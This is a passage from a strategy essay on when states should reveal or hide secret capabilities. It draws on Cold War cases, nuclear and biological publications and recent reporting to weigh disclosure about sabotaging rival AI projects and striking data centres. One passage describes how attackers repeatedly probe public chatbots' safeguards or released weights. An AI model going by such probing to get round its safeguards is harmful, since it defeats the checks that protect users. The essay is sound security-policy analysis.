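Disclosure makes the rival more worried than before only if *c*, the share of the capability it can counter, is below 1 − 0.3/0.8, or 62.5 per cent. But this rival will stop only if *c* is below 50 per cent. If *c* is between 50 and 62.5 per cent, disclosure worries the rival without changing its decision, and the deterrer has lost more than half of its ability to disrupt the project. If *c* is above 62.5 per cent, disclosure makes the rival more confident than before.

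The deterrer is safer if it has other methods. *Selective Disclosure* (Mahnken, 2020) suggests that a state which repeatedly reveals hidden capabilities may gain a reputation for having more. Suppose the rival counters 70 per cent of the disclosed capability, leaving it a 0.24 chance of stopping the project, but now suspects a second capability with an independent 0.3 chance. The rival's estimate of the total chance of disruption becomes 1 − (0.76 × 0.7), or about 0.47, and it stops the project after all.

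Countermeasures also take time. If the rival needs five years to counter 70 per cent of the capability, the deterrer keeps much of its advantage during those years. That might be enough for MAIM, which is meant only to gain time.

### The hunt for Soviet submarines

Green and Long tested their theory on American efforts to find Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles. In the 1960s the US Navy was very good at tracking them. American leaders believed this would give them early warning of a major war, which they had few other ways to get. They also feared that the Soviets could counter the tracking fairly easily if they learned about it, for example by making their submarines quieter. The capability was unique and fragile, and the United States kept it secret, as the theory predicts.

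A spy ring led by John Walker, who worked for the US Navy, revealed the secret to the Soviet Union but not to the public. The Soviets had been sending submarines close to the American coast. After some awkward interim designs, they built missiles with a much longer range and kept the submarines in defended "bastions" near home. The United States took years to recover even part of what it had lost.

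In the 1980s American admirals spoke much more openly about their ability to find Soviet submarines, including in testimony to Congress. They were confident that the Soviets would struggle to build truly quiet submarines, even if they knew a good deal about how exposed their existing ones were. One former policymaker told Green and Long that the Americans wanted to show the Soviets "the mountain" of US military and industrial strength and convince them it was too high to climb.

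Holmes (2020), who teaches maritime strategy at the Naval War College, argues in *Article Review 145* that a state can show a capability without giving everything away. A navy, for instance, could convince others that it can hit ships from a great distance while hiding crucial technical data about its missiles and sensors.

Green and Long wrote in *Conceal or Reveal?* that the case confirmed their predictions, but those predictions concern when a state will disclose a capability, not whether the disclosure will deter its rival. Long judged the disclosures of the 1980s "fairly effective" at influencing the military competition. But the most dramatic Soviet change followed the spy ring's revelations, not an American announcement. Long admits that he and Green never found a satisfactory way to include espionage in their theory.

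The retreat to the bastions may have had other causes. Holmes points out that it suited a long-standing Soviet preference for defence and longer-range missiles made it possible. The Americans did not entirely foresee the retreat either. They had thought the Soviets could fix the problem fairly easily, but the redesign was slow and hugely expensive.

American intentions were fairly easy to guess by the 1970s, which complicates the contrast between the silent 1960s and the talkative 1980s. The Center for Naval Analyses, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, reviewed American statements in *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security, 1970 to 1985* (1986) and concluded that a reasonable analyst could have inferred from them that Soviet missile submarines were targets. But a rival that knows what a state would like to do may still be unsure how well it could do it, and the later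 disclosures addressed that doubt.

### Stealth aircraft and a rigged missile test

Green and Long expect a state to reveal a capability that its rival would struggle to counter. Thomas Mahnken, writing as president of a defence research institute in Washington, adds that a state may want its rival to try, because spending heavily on defences would leave the rival with less to spend on attack.

His example of a weapon the Americans developed openly is the B-1, a bomber that could fly very low to evade Soviet radar. From 1945 to the early 1960s the Soviet Union spent more on air defence than on nuclear weapons, so American strategists had good reason to expect that a new bomber would encourage it to spend even more. Keeping the B-1 secret would have defeated this purpose.

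The United States was more selective about the F-117 attack aircraft and the B-2 bomber, which used stealth technology to avoid radar detection. In August 1980 Harold Brown, the defence secretary, announced that the country was developing technology that "alters the military balance significantly". The F-117 entered service in 1983, but the Pentagon did not unveil it until November 1988, twelve days before it displayed the B-2. In the meantime, Moscow knew that the Americans were pursuing stealth but had few precise details about the aircraft.

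According to Mahnken, the Soviet military increased its air defence budget by 8 per cent a year after the F-117 entered service. American analysts had unusually good evidence that these efforts would take a long time to succeed. Adolf Tolkachev, an engineer at a Soviet radar design bureau, spied for the United States from 1977 to 1985. American intelligence estimated in 1985 that stealth aircraft could penetrate Soviet defences for at least another decade.

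The Americans may also have misled the Soviets about how stealth worked. Green and Long cite a former CIA official's claim that the Pentagon introduced false information after French intelligence discovered what Soviet spies were looking for. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence that the Soviets had a system for detecting stealth aircraft. Green and Long think the Soviets had learned enough to take stealth seriously but not enough to defeat it.

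Mahnken's shorter article (2021) presents the unveiling of the two aircraft as part of a decades-long effort to impose costs on the Soviet Union. His longer account makes the timing look less deliberate. Brown made his announcement during an election campaign, partly to deflect criticism of President Carter's decision to cancel the B-1. It shocked the programme's managers, although the project would soon have needed a budget too large to hide. The Reagan administration had accused Carter of playing politics with the secret, so it waited until just after the 1988 election to unveil the F-117. The case shows that partial disclosure can work, but it doesn't show that governments plan it well.

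Secrecy may have added 10 to 15 per cent to the price of the B-2, and it can make a weapon less effective if too few people are allowed to practise with it. The French army developed an early machine gun, the *mitrailleuse*, in such secrecy during the 1860s that the army had little chance to work out how to use it, and the gun had minimal effect on the Franco-Prussian War.

In the Homing Overlay Experiment of 1983 and 1984, the Americans went beyond selective disclosure into deception. The experiment tested whether an interceptor could hit a ballistic missile in flight. The directors planned to blow up the target if the interceptor came close, so that a near miss would look like a hit. The first three interceptors missed by too much for this to work. For the fourth test, the directors removed the explosives but illuminated the target to make it easier to find, and officials reported a successful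 hit.

The Pentagon ended the deception because it was hard to manage, early failures had made it difficult to present the system as reliable, and the Soviets might doubt American technology that really worked if they discovered the bluff. The *New York Times* reported in 1993 that the test had fooled the Kremlin and also Congress, which was responsible for overseeing the programme. Soviet leaders took American missile defence seriously, but the Soviet ambassador whom Mahnken quotes was describing their reaction to a statement by President Reagan, so his account is weak evidence that the rigged test fooled anyone in Moscow.

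Mahnken also doubts that the United States could use the same strategy against China. The Soviet economy was so much smaller than the American one that the United States could start an expensive competition, spend more than the Soviets, and still gain an advantage. He thinks each exchange with China would have to cost the United States much less than it cost China.

### Copying

A rival that learns about a capability may copy it as well as counter it. David Allison and Stephen Herzog discussed this danger in an exchange with Green and Long, *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks* (2020). It is a problem for the theory because a capability can be hard to counter but easy to copy. Uniqueness and responsiveness might then both favour disclosure, yet the rival could soon use the same capability against the state that disclosed it. Other countries would learn from the disclosure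 too.

The American bomber programmes offer some support for this worry. Mahnken notes that the B-1 influenced the Soviet Tu-160, which looks similar. Theft is a separate problem from disclosure. Ernest Herold, a former NATO official who joined Long on the International Security podcast, linked China's J-20 fighter to months of Chinese access to data from the maker of the American F-35. Long replied that it was unclear how much sensitive technology China had obtained beyond the aircraft's basic shape.

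Green and Long's framework offers a partial answer to the risk of copying. A state can slow rivals down by showing what a capability can do but not how it works. Some capabilities, like the submarine programme the Americans displayed in the 1980s, also depend on an industrial base that a rival cannot quickly build. This answer is weaker for AI because a laboratory that learns what a rival's system can do may already have the chips and engineers to build its own.

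### Revealing a secret during a crisis

Green and Long concentrated on peacetime. In *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in December 2024, Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu asked when a state should reveal a secret capability during a crisis. They built a formal model, a simplified mathematical description of how two states bargain, because states hide or exaggerate their power and evidence from past crises is therefore uneven. In the model, an aggressor and a defender compete over something that neither wants to share, and neither knows exactly how strong or determined the other is.

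The model identified three situations in which revealing a secret could be rational:

- A state can reveal a capability as a substitute for direct military pressure. This works if the state is much stronger than its rival realises, and if the rival notices the disclosure and understands it.
- When the two sides are about equally strong, a state can reveal a capability to make a reckless rival reconsider. The state needs to know a good deal about the rival's leaders and why they are taking risks.
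- A state can reveal a capability to compensate for evidence that it is weak. Jensen and colleagues expect Russia to show off new weapons because its forces have performed poorly in Ukraine.

One example is a Chinese air and naval quarantine of Taiwan. If the United States were confident of its military advantage, it could demonstrate a new weapon instead of sending more ships and aircraft. If the two sides were evenly matched and China's leaders were gambling because they feared losses at home, the United States might still demonstrate one to remind them of the danger.

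The advice about reckless rivals is the least convincing, because it assumes they will respond sensibly to better information. A government that expects to lose badly by holding back (a low *H* in the formula for deterrence) might go ahead even if it accepts that it will probably fail. The conclusions also follow from the model's assumptions rather than from data on how real crises ended.

Long's warning about crises also applies here. Jensen and colleagues want disclosure to give negotiators time, but the rival can use the same time to develop countermeasures. Whether disclosure is worthwhile depends on what the negotiators can achieve. A year's delay in an AI project might be very valuable if the two governments were close to agreeing on inspections. If they were not, the rival could spend the year repairing its networks and then restart the project.

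### What a state could reveal about its AI capabilities

Applied to AI, the theory has different implications at each level of disclosure. A government with several ways to disrupt a rival's large AI project could announce that it has them without naming any. The rival might search its networks more carefully, but it would not know where to look. To make the claim believable, the government could give up one capability, perhaps by telling the rival about a flaw in its software. The rival would fix that flaw and wonder how many others there were. Mahnken similarly suggests revealing capabilities that are nearly obsolete, since the state will soon lose them anyway.

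AI strengthens the case for both disclosure and concealment. Systems that find software flaws quickly favour disclosure because they make each flaw easier to replace and, as Axelrod and Iliev's model implies, less worth saving if others will soon discover it. But a rival can use similar systems to find and repair its own weaknesses, which favours concealment. Governments would have to judge which effect was stronger for each capability, and the answer could change within months.

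A deterrer can publish its red line but needs to protect how it would find out that a rival had crossed it. If it relied on one informant inside a laboratory, it should hide that source, which it could easily lose and might be unable to replace. It has less reason to hide its use of satellites, which rivals already expect. Strategic ambiguity, which MAIM's proponents also favour, would go further and leave the position of the line unclear.

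A state can be fairly open about responses that are hard to counter, such as a missile strike, but it should nearly always keep its working methods secret, because knowing them would help a rival counter or copy the capability.

A state can deter a rival by revealing that it knows the rival's weaknesses, but publishing its own usually doesn't help. Mahnken recalls that President Kennedy ended a Soviet bluff by letting Nikita Khrushchev know that the Americans knew they led in ballistic missiles.

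In January 2026, the Pentagon issued its AI strategy as a public memorandum with a classified annex. In the memorandum, it told the armed forces to adopt AI faster and set out its leading projects. A foreign analyst could learn from this where the Americans were directing money and effort, but not how well their systems worked. An outsider can't tell whether the annex describes a formidable capability or contains nothing that would surprise a rival.

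### Attackers who can try again

Green and Long consider what a state should reveal about a capability it might use against others. Defenders face a similar choice about their protections. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), Peter Swire, an American law professor, proposed a way to decide. He argued that the common saying among computer security experts, "there is no security through obscurity", and the wartime slogan "loose lips sink ships" suit different conditions.

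In his model, the value of secrecy depends on how often attackers can probe a defence, how much they learn each time, and how easily they share what they learn. Imagine a fort with a hidden pit in front of its gate. The pit may stop the first attack, and if nobody escapes to describe it, it may stop the next one too. But if attackers can approach the fort every day, survive their mistakes and warn each other, they will soon know where the pit is. The defenders then gain little by keeping it secret, and might do better to ask other people how to improve it.

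Many software defences resemble the second fort. Attackers can buy a popular program, test it thousands of times at home and post their discoveries online. They would learn little from disclosure that they would not soon find out themselves, but it can help the program's makers and users improve their security. Some secrets are still worth keeping, such as a password on a system that locks out anyone who guesses wrongly a few times.

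Many attackers can repeatedly test the safeguards on a public chatbot and compare results, so hiding how the safeguards work offers only brief protection. If a company releases the model's weights, attackers can experiment on their own computers without the company noticing. Secrecy protects an alarm inside a data centre for longer, because few intruders will encounter it and those whom the guards catch cannot easily warn others.

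AI agents make repeated attacks easier, which should weaken the case for keeping many software defences secret. Swire's reasoning also suggests a drawback to climbing MAIM's escalation ladder slowly. The target learns something about the deterrer's methods from each mild act of sabotage it notices, so the deterrer may have fewer secrets left when it reaches the more serious steps.

### Bluffs and outside authors

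Selective disclosure invites bluffing because the state hides the evidence a rival would need to check its claims. At a 1955 air show, the Soviet Union flew a small fleet of M-4 bombers in a way that made it look much larger. The display added to American fears of a "bomber gap", and the United States built more bombers of its own. Mahnken nevertheless suggests that the United States might sometimes hint at capabilities it does not have. Such hints could complicate a rival's plans, but they would also give the rival a reason to doubt honest disclosures.

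Rivals can also form the wrong impression without any deception. Holmes cites the strategist Edward Luttwak, who observed that Soviet warships looked formidable because they carried their missiles, guns and antennae on deck. American ships were better but looked unimpressive because they stored their missiles inside their hulls. Counting data centres could mislead observers of AI projects in the same way.

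A government also needs to know what secrets it has before it can choose which to reveal. Green and Long found that very few American officials had a full picture of the country's clandestine capabilities, and that those who did were senior and very busy. In war games, even participants with security clearances sometimes weren't told what the secret weapons were and had to assume they would work. One organiser called these weapons "magic pixie dust". Officials without this information are not well placed to decide which capabilities the country could safely reveal.

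Even a well-informed government does not control what other people publish. *Aviation Week* reported on stealth research in June 1975, five years before Brown's announcement. AI research involves many more companies and universities than stealth research did. Herold observed that technology companies have traditionally favoured sharing and open standards, although they soon learn what government clients need to keep secret.

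Outside authors would struggle to follow a government's plan for selective disclosure even if they wanted to. They do not know which capabilities the government is hiding, so they cannot tell which of their own ideas would expose one. Officials could ask an author to remove a dangerous passage, but the request would confirm that the passage mattered.

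## Do rivals learn anything from publications that they would not have known?

A publication does not help a rival that already has the information or cannot use it, and it gives little help to one that would have found the information within a few months anyway.

Some invented numbers show how these conditions interact. Suppose a paper outlines a way to disrupt AI projects without explaining how to do it.

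| Reader | Chance the idea is new | Years to find it otherwise | Chance of being able to act on it | Usable head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major power | 10% | 0.5 | 90% | About 2 weeks |
| Small state | 40% | 3 | 20% | About 3 months |
| Terrorist group | 80% | 10 | 2% | About 2 months |

The last column is the product of the other three. The major power learns the least, and the terrorist group can do the least with what it learns, so the small state gains the longest head start. A major power might still do more harm with a two-week head start than a terrorist group with two months. A paper that published a working method would change the table, because weak readers would be more likely to be able to act.

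Nobody has real figures on how much rivals learn from publications about AI. There is better evidence about nuclear and biological weapons, where people have argued over particular publications since 1945.

### The Smyth Report and its Soviet readers

A few days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US Army released an official account of the Manhattan Project by the physicist Henry Smyth. In an article published by the International Atomic Energy Agency, Smyth recalled that the report might help to justify the money spent, but those responsible for it cared far more about explaining how much the bomb would change the world. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, kept sensitive details out but allowed a broad description of which approaches had worked, because he expected newspapers to reveal that much anyway. Critics at the time thought the broad description was more important to withhold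 than the details, since a country that knew which approach to take would discover the details as it went along.

The Soviet Union soon published a careful Russian translation. When the American physicist Arnold Kramish reviewed it in 1948, he found in it a sentence that the Americans had cut from their second edition. He concluded that at least one Soviet expert had studied the report closely and had probably noticed the passages the Americans hoped everyone would miss. The cut had little chance of working, because the British edition still contained the sentence.

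The report also reached Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn in a Soviet labour camp. In *The Gulag Archipelago*, he recalls giving a talk about it to other prisoners. One of them, the biologist and radiation expert Nikolai Timofeev-Ressovsky, knew nothing about the bomb but could fill in some of what Solzhenitsyn had forgotten or failed to understand. Historians treat the book with caution, but if the story is true, it illustrates how much more an expert can get from a document than a layman can.

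The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, earlier than many Americans had expected. This does not show that the Smyth Report helped, because those expectations were not a reliable guide to how long the Soviets would have needed without it. According to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, Groves gave three different ranges for the Soviet timeline over three months in 1945.

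Soviet spies had also supplied secret information, including detailed material from the physicist Klaus Fuchs before the Smyth Report came out. *Soviet nuclear espionage in the USA during world War II* says that a Soviet interview with Niels Bohr in November 1945 provided what was still missing. That claim is doubtful, because Hans Bethe and two other physicists later examined Bohr's answers and found almost nothing in them that wasn't in the Smyth Report.

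The Smyth Report, the official American account of the atomic bomb project, may have been useful even to the Soviet government, which had good spies. Only a few Soviet scientists could see the stolen documents, but any engineer on the Soviet project could read the report. Soviet officials could also check what their spies told them against it. An AI strategy paper could help a rival in the same way, by giving officials without access to secret intelligence something they can read and discuss.

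### What newcomers could work out for themselves

In 1964 the Livermore laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, asked two physicists with new doctorates to design one using only unclassified publications. The project was called the Nth Country Experiment, after the unknown next country that might build a bomb, and the National Security Archive has published records of it. Managers made the physicists communicate with the supervising committee in writing so that colleagues could not give hints through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions".

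The participants in the Nth Country Experiment had a final nuclear weapon design by the end of 1966. James Frank, a Livermore weapons designer, later told them that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang". Wellerstein (2012), a historian of nuclear secrecy, describes the result in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* as an official finding that weapon design had essentially no secrets left.

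That finding needs some qualification. Two reviewers at the laboratory used computer programs that the physicists did not have and got different results. The Nuclear Museum notes that heavy redactions make it hard to tell how serious the disagreement was. Frank also doubted that just any three physicists could have done as well, since these three were in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates. Unlike the Manhattan Project's scientists, they knew that a bomb was possible and could draw on two decades of later research.

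The experiment suggests roughly how much a published design would have helped a state in the 1960s. The physicists needed about three person-years to produce theirs. A plant to make the nuclear material would have cost about $60 million to build and about $10 million a year to run, and would have employed several hundred people. A state that could afford the plant could easily afford three physicists, so publication would have saved it little. Publication could matter more to a terrorist group that had stolen the material, because the design might then be its main obstacle.

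The US government still withholds the list of publications that the physicists used, although every publication on it was public. Withholding the list makes sense if finding the right sources was a large part of the work, which is the concern behind Bostrom's idea of an attention hazard.

Howard Morland, a journalist with little scientific training and no access to secrets, made a similar attempt in the 1970s. He used interviews and public sources to piece together an account of how the hydrogen bomb works. He wanted to show that secrecy was stifling debate about nuclear weapons. In March 1979 the US government persuaded a judge to stop *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, from publishing his article. In September another newspaper printed a letter with similar information from a second amateur, Charles Hansen. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published Morland's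 article that November.

Five countries already had hydrogen bombs by then, and nobody has shown that Morland's article helped another country build one. That is weak evidence, because a government that had used the article would have had no reason to admit it. A better reason to think the article helped little is that the Livermore physicists, who were much better qualified than most of the magazine's readers, saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without test explosions.

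Anyone who did read Morland's article for guidance probably also learned something from the lawsuit. A foreign scientist could not easily have told whether an amateur's theory was correct, but the government indicated by suing that Morland was close enough to the truth to worry it.

### Al-Qaeda and the public warnings

Readers rarely say what they learned from a publication, but Ayman al-Zawahiri, then a senior al-Qaeda leader, did so in an April 1999 message. He wrote that al-Qaeda had noticed biological and chemical weapons only after "the enemy drew our attention to them", because its enemies kept worrying in public that such weapons were easy to make. A journalist found the message on a computer he bought in Kabul after the American invasion, and René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna quote it in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa'ida's Anthrax Program*.

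Zawahiri may have been thinking of William Cohen, the American defence secretary, who held up a bag of sugar on television in 1997 to illustrate the danger of anthrax. Investigators reportedly found a photograph of this in Afghanistan. The message also lists scientific articles and books that he wanted a colleague to obtain, so al-Qaeda was reading specialist literature as well as watching the news.

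The message is the best evidence in any of these cases that public discussion gave an enemy an idea. But other evidence suggests al-Qaeda was already interested in weapons of mass destruction. Pita and Gunaratna write that the organisation had a committee for such weapons in the early 1990s. George Tenet, who directed the CIA at the time of the message, traced al-Qaeda's interest to the nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway by the cult Aum Shinrikyo in 1995. Harmouch (2026) attributes the programme to a longstanding ambition, and notes that Osama bin Laden called acquiring such weapons a religious duty. These accounts are compatible with the message if al-Qaeda already wanted weapons of mass destruction and the public warnings directed it towards a particular kind.

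The warnings did not give al-Qaeda the ability to make a biological weapon. Its programme began with only $2,000 to $4,000. Zawahiri thought that hiring a specialist would be quickest, but the first one failed to get what he needed, and Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His successor had only a bachelor's degree in science. Al-Qaeda abandoned its laboratory when the Americans invaded in 2001.

Zawahiri had picked up the mistaken impression that the weapons were easy to make. A public warning that exaggerates how easy an attack would be may attract people who then fail. That is hardly a reason to exaggerate, because the warning might also attract a more capable group.

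### The dispute over bird flu research

In 2011, research teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States and Japan altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread between mammals in the laboratory. They hoped to learn how a pandemic might begin. That December, a US government advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish the results without the methods. Flu researchers agreed to suspend such experiments the following month and did not resume them for about a year.

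A meeting at the World Health Organization in February 2012 favoured full publication, partly because nobody had a practical way to share the methods only with the scientists and health officials who needed them. In March the American board reviewed the revised papers and changed its mind, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Both had appeared in full by the end of June.

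Fouchier had already described his result at a conference in September 2011, so keeping the methods secret could not have hidden that the experiment had succeeded. A skilled laboratory that knew this could have looked for its own method with more confidence of finding one. People with a suitable laboratory but less experience with flu had the most to gain from the full papers.

No known attack has used the published work. That is reassuring, but very few groups have tried to make biological weapons, so an attack by now was unlikely whatever the journals did. The risk of an accident in a laboratory that repeated the experiments is also hard to judge from a few years without a known disaster.

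### Why instructions are often not enough

Much of what a skilled person knows is tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and working with others, and which they find hard to write down. Reading a good book about surgery, for example, does not make someone a surgeon. In briefings on the Nth Country Experiment, Frank said many people had believed the atomic bomb had a secret that would fit on a few pieces of paper. He thought stolen blueprints could convey some basic facts, but that most technical people would expect understanding to be much harder to transfer.

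Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made the classic case for this view in a 1995 article on nuclear weapons design. They described designers developing their judgement as a group, with senior colleagues reviewing the proposals of younger ones. If they are right, a country that kept every document but let its experienced designers retire without training successors could lose some of its ability to make nuclear weapons.

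Biological weapons programmes have had the same trouble. Pita and Gunaratna point out that even the American and Soviet programmes, with large teams of specialists, had to abandon some lines of work. Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and equipment, but its attempt to attack Tokyo with anthrax in 1993 failed. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found that past programmes often struggled to make a usable weapon even after obtaining a dangerous microbe.

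This is good evidence that a lack of general ideas is seldom the main obstacle for a weak group. It is less reassuring about major powers, which already employ people with the necessary skills. China, for example, could in principle learn from an American strategy paper that a particular target was worth its hackers' time.

Tacit knowledge may protect AI less well than it has protected weapons. Anyone who downloads a model's weights gets a working system without learning how its developers trained it. AI systems that are good at hacking may also supply skills that a group lacks. The history of failed weapons programmes is therefore better evidence about the effect of publishing an escalation ladder than about the effect of releasing a capable model.

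### What Chinese analysts already knew

Hendrycks and Khoja claim that spies and military hackers would plan such operations anyway. This is plausible, but it is based on the purpose of their organisations, not on evidence of what Chinese agencies have done. The idea that Chinese analysts are as alert as American ones is also an assumption.

*Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng, 2025) gives some support to this assumption. It appeared in *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of the Chinese armed forces, about six weeks before Hendrycks and colleagues published MAIM. Rong and Hu both work at China's National Defense University. Hu, who has held the rank of major general, was the chief designer of the Chinese military's first large-scale computer war-gaming system. They warned that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could favour the attacker so heavily that the best defence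 would be to strike first. They also discussed whether AGI might become the ultimate deterrent, and urged readers to guard against a surprise attack by an adversary that had it.

Chinese officers therefore did not need MAIM to connect advanced AI with deterrence and pre-emptive attack. But Rong and Hu were writing about the use of AI in war, and did not propose sabotaging a foreign laboratory to stop it from building a dangerous system or describe a ladder of responses. Their article shows that Chinese strategists had reached some of MAIM's premises independently, but not whether they had reached its main proposal.

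The article also shows that Chinese officers use foreign publications. Rong and Hu drew on American research in which language models launched nuclear attacks in simulated conflicts, and on warnings by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton that people might lose control of AI. Yet their article had no visible follow-up. According to its English translator, Chinese military writing in 2025 and 2026 turned to practical matters such as buying AI systems and using models from DeepSeek. If MAIM had greatly impressed Chinese officers, they might have discussed superintelligence and deterrence more in public, although they could have moved the discussion into classified channels.

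A government with good intelligence can still learn from a published argument. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney expects China to follow American AI development closely through espionage, but he notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. Spies can report how large a new model is, but not what the world would be like if its successors surpassed human beings. Delaney gives only about a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence.

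Delaney lists making China more aware of the risks of a race among the policies that would make sense for someone who favours MAIM. This creates a difficulty for people who defend publishing MAIM on the ground that rivals already understand it, because China can become more aware only if it has something left to learn or take seriously. A defender could answer that publication creates common knowledge even when it teaches nobody a new fact. A defender could also concede that rivals learn something from publication but argue that this is good, because a rival who learns to fear superintelligence is more likely to agree to limits.

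Chinese writing that discusses MAIM by name is hard to find, and there is no clear public sign that the Chinese government has used the proposal. This proves little, because a military study of how to sabotage American data centres would almost certainly be secret. Ideas can also spread without a public record. Tsinghua University's centre for international security, CISS, has held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, since October 2019. If a Chinese official began to talk about escalation ladders for AI, an outsider could not easily tell whether the idea came from a paper or a conversation.

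### How one American proposal reached China

A more recent proposal is easier to trace. On 27 August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that often advises the government, published *Superpowers and AGI* by Jacob Stokes, a former White House official. The Taiwanese outlet i-Media reported in *US Think Tank Lists "Bombing Chinese AI Data Centres" as an Option* (2026) that Stokes recommended exercises to explore how and when the United States might intervene to stop China from developing artificial general intelligence. At an online event a week later, he said American agencies should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures, which could include military strikes on Chinese data centres.

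The proposal differs from MAIM because it concerns what one country might do to the other. It drew a quick response in China after the *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported on the event on 4 September. That evening Hu Xijin, a former editor of the nationalist Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, published a long commentary, *If the US Strikes Chinese Data Centres, Hit Targets on Its Soil* (Hu, 2026). Hu focused on what the proposal showed about American intentions and did not treat the vulnerability of data centres as a discovery. He warned readers not to dismiss the idea as one man's fantasy, pointing out that Stokes had worked in government and might return, and that one of CNAS's founders had later held a senior post in the White House.

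Other Chinese-language coverage also focused on motives. *Reckless Talk of Attacking Chinese Data Centres Shows America Is Anxious* (Kankan News, 2026) quoted an AI researcher in Shanghai. Huaqiao Wang's *Extremely Reckless* (2026) condemned the proposal but acknowledged that a think-tank report was not an American government decision.

Hu hoped that a Chinese think tank would respond to the proposal with policy recommendations of its own. The American report would then have served as a template, which is one effect that advocates of secrecy fear. There is no sign so far that a think tank has done so. Hu also called for retaliation if the United States ever carried out such a strike. His commentary is poor evidence of what the Chinese government learned because, as he observed, officials in both countries avoid discussing such scenarios in public.

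A remark by Stokes in Huaqiao Wang's article complicates the claim that agencies plan everything anyway. He said that for decades the American government and its intelligence agencies had not organised themselves to acquire technical secrets through espionage. If he is right, at least one major power had not made all the preparations that Hendrycks and Khoja would expect. He may not know about classified plans, and his remark concerns stealing technology, not sabotaging it. Still, an agency may not have done everything it has a mandate to do.

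Within days, *The Americans Are Truly Anxious* (Hu, 2026) reported to Chinese readers that on 8 September Michael Ellis, the deputy director of the CIA, had called private Chinese companies in AI and other advanced industries legitimate targets for intelligence work. A rival could learn more about American policy from that statement than from Stokes's report, because Ellis was speaking for an agency that could act on what he said.

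Hu's second commentary also mentions American reports that China is building large data centres in thinly populated parts of the north and north-west. China launched a national programme to move computing westwards in 2022, three years before the American paper on MAIM, largely to use cheaper energy and land. So although the locations are consistent with the paper's advice to keep data centres away from cities, they don't show that China was following it.

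### The attacks on data centres in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, during Iran's war with the United States and Israel, Iranian drones struck Amazon cloud data centres. Amazon said drones had "directly struck" two sites in the United Arab Emirates and that a drone landing near a site in Bahrain had damaged it (Fortune, 2026). According to the Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, this was the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud companies (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*). Amazon expected a long recovery because of the physical damage (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026).

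There is no public evidence that Iran got the idea of attacking data centres from American strategists, although the attacks came a year after Hendrycks and colleagues had described physical attacks on data centres as a step in their escalation ladder. *Iranian drone strikes disrupt AWS data centers in UAE and Bahrain*, which is not a strong source, reports that the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces, said it had targeted the Bahrain site because the site handled work for the US military. That explanation is plausible. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* notes that the American military used Amazon's cloud to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude, and possibly other systems.

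A country at war has obvious reasons to attack buildings it thinks are helping its enemy. Iran did not say it was trying to stop anyone from building superintelligence, and the damaged sites also supported banks, food delivery and ride-sharing services. Iranian planners would have needed to know where the buildings were and who used them, which they could not have learned from MAIM.

The attacks probably reduced how much rivals could learn from anything published afterwards. Since March 2026 anyone who follows the news has known that drones can put large data centres out of action. When Stokes discussed strikes on Chinese data centres that September, a military planner in Beijing would almost certainly have already thought of them as targets. The planner could still have learned that a former White House official was willing to consider such strikes to stop an AI project.

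### What would settle the question

The most direct evidence would be an internal document in which a rival's officials explained what they had learned. Zawahiri's message is valuable because he did not write it for the public and said where he got the idea. A Chinese military study that cited MAIM would be less conclusive, because officials sometimes cite a foreign paper to win support for a plan they already had. Historians would also want earlier drafts to see whether the paper had changed anything.

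Such evidence may take decades to emerge. The Livermore physicists finished their work in 1967, but their report didn't attract wide attention until 2003. The US government was still withholding much of it in 2025. China might never open the relevant archives. Captured documents and defectors could provide answers sooner, but the agencies that obtained them would probably keep those answers secret.

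Before the archives open, researchers could check whether Chinese builders began to bury or disperse the data centres used for the most advanced AI after March 2025, when MAIM appeared. They would need to compare these sites with ordinary data centres, since a change that affected both might have more to do with energy prices or general security. They would also need to check that the change had not started earlier, as the move westwards had. The evidence would be clearest up to February 2026, because after that, events in the Gulf alone could have led a government to protect its data centres.

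## Does disclosing weaknesses help defenders before it helps attackers?

A publication that reveals a weakness to a rival may also reach the people who can repair it. If they repair it before the rival can attack, the publication has made them safer. Software engineers have argued for decades about disclosing weaknesses, and many now follow a routine that gives defenders time to start repairs before attackers learn of the weakness.

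### How coordinated disclosure works

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure means telling the maker of a flawed product first and the public later. Someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the maker, or to a coordinating body if several makers use the same code. The maker checks the report, and the two sides agree on a publication date, often about 90 days away. The maker then releases a patch with a public notice. The finder may publish the technical details at once or wait until more users have installed the patch. If the maker does nothing, the finder can still publish on the agreed date.

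The prospect of publication gives software makers a reason to hurry, and publication itself speeds them up further. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) used records from two large collections of reported flaws to measure how disclosure affected patching. They found that disclosure made makers 137 per cent more likely to patch. The 2010 journal version gives about the same figure, with disclosure multiplying the chance of a patch at any given moment by nearly two and a half. Makers also patched severe flaws faster than minor ones.

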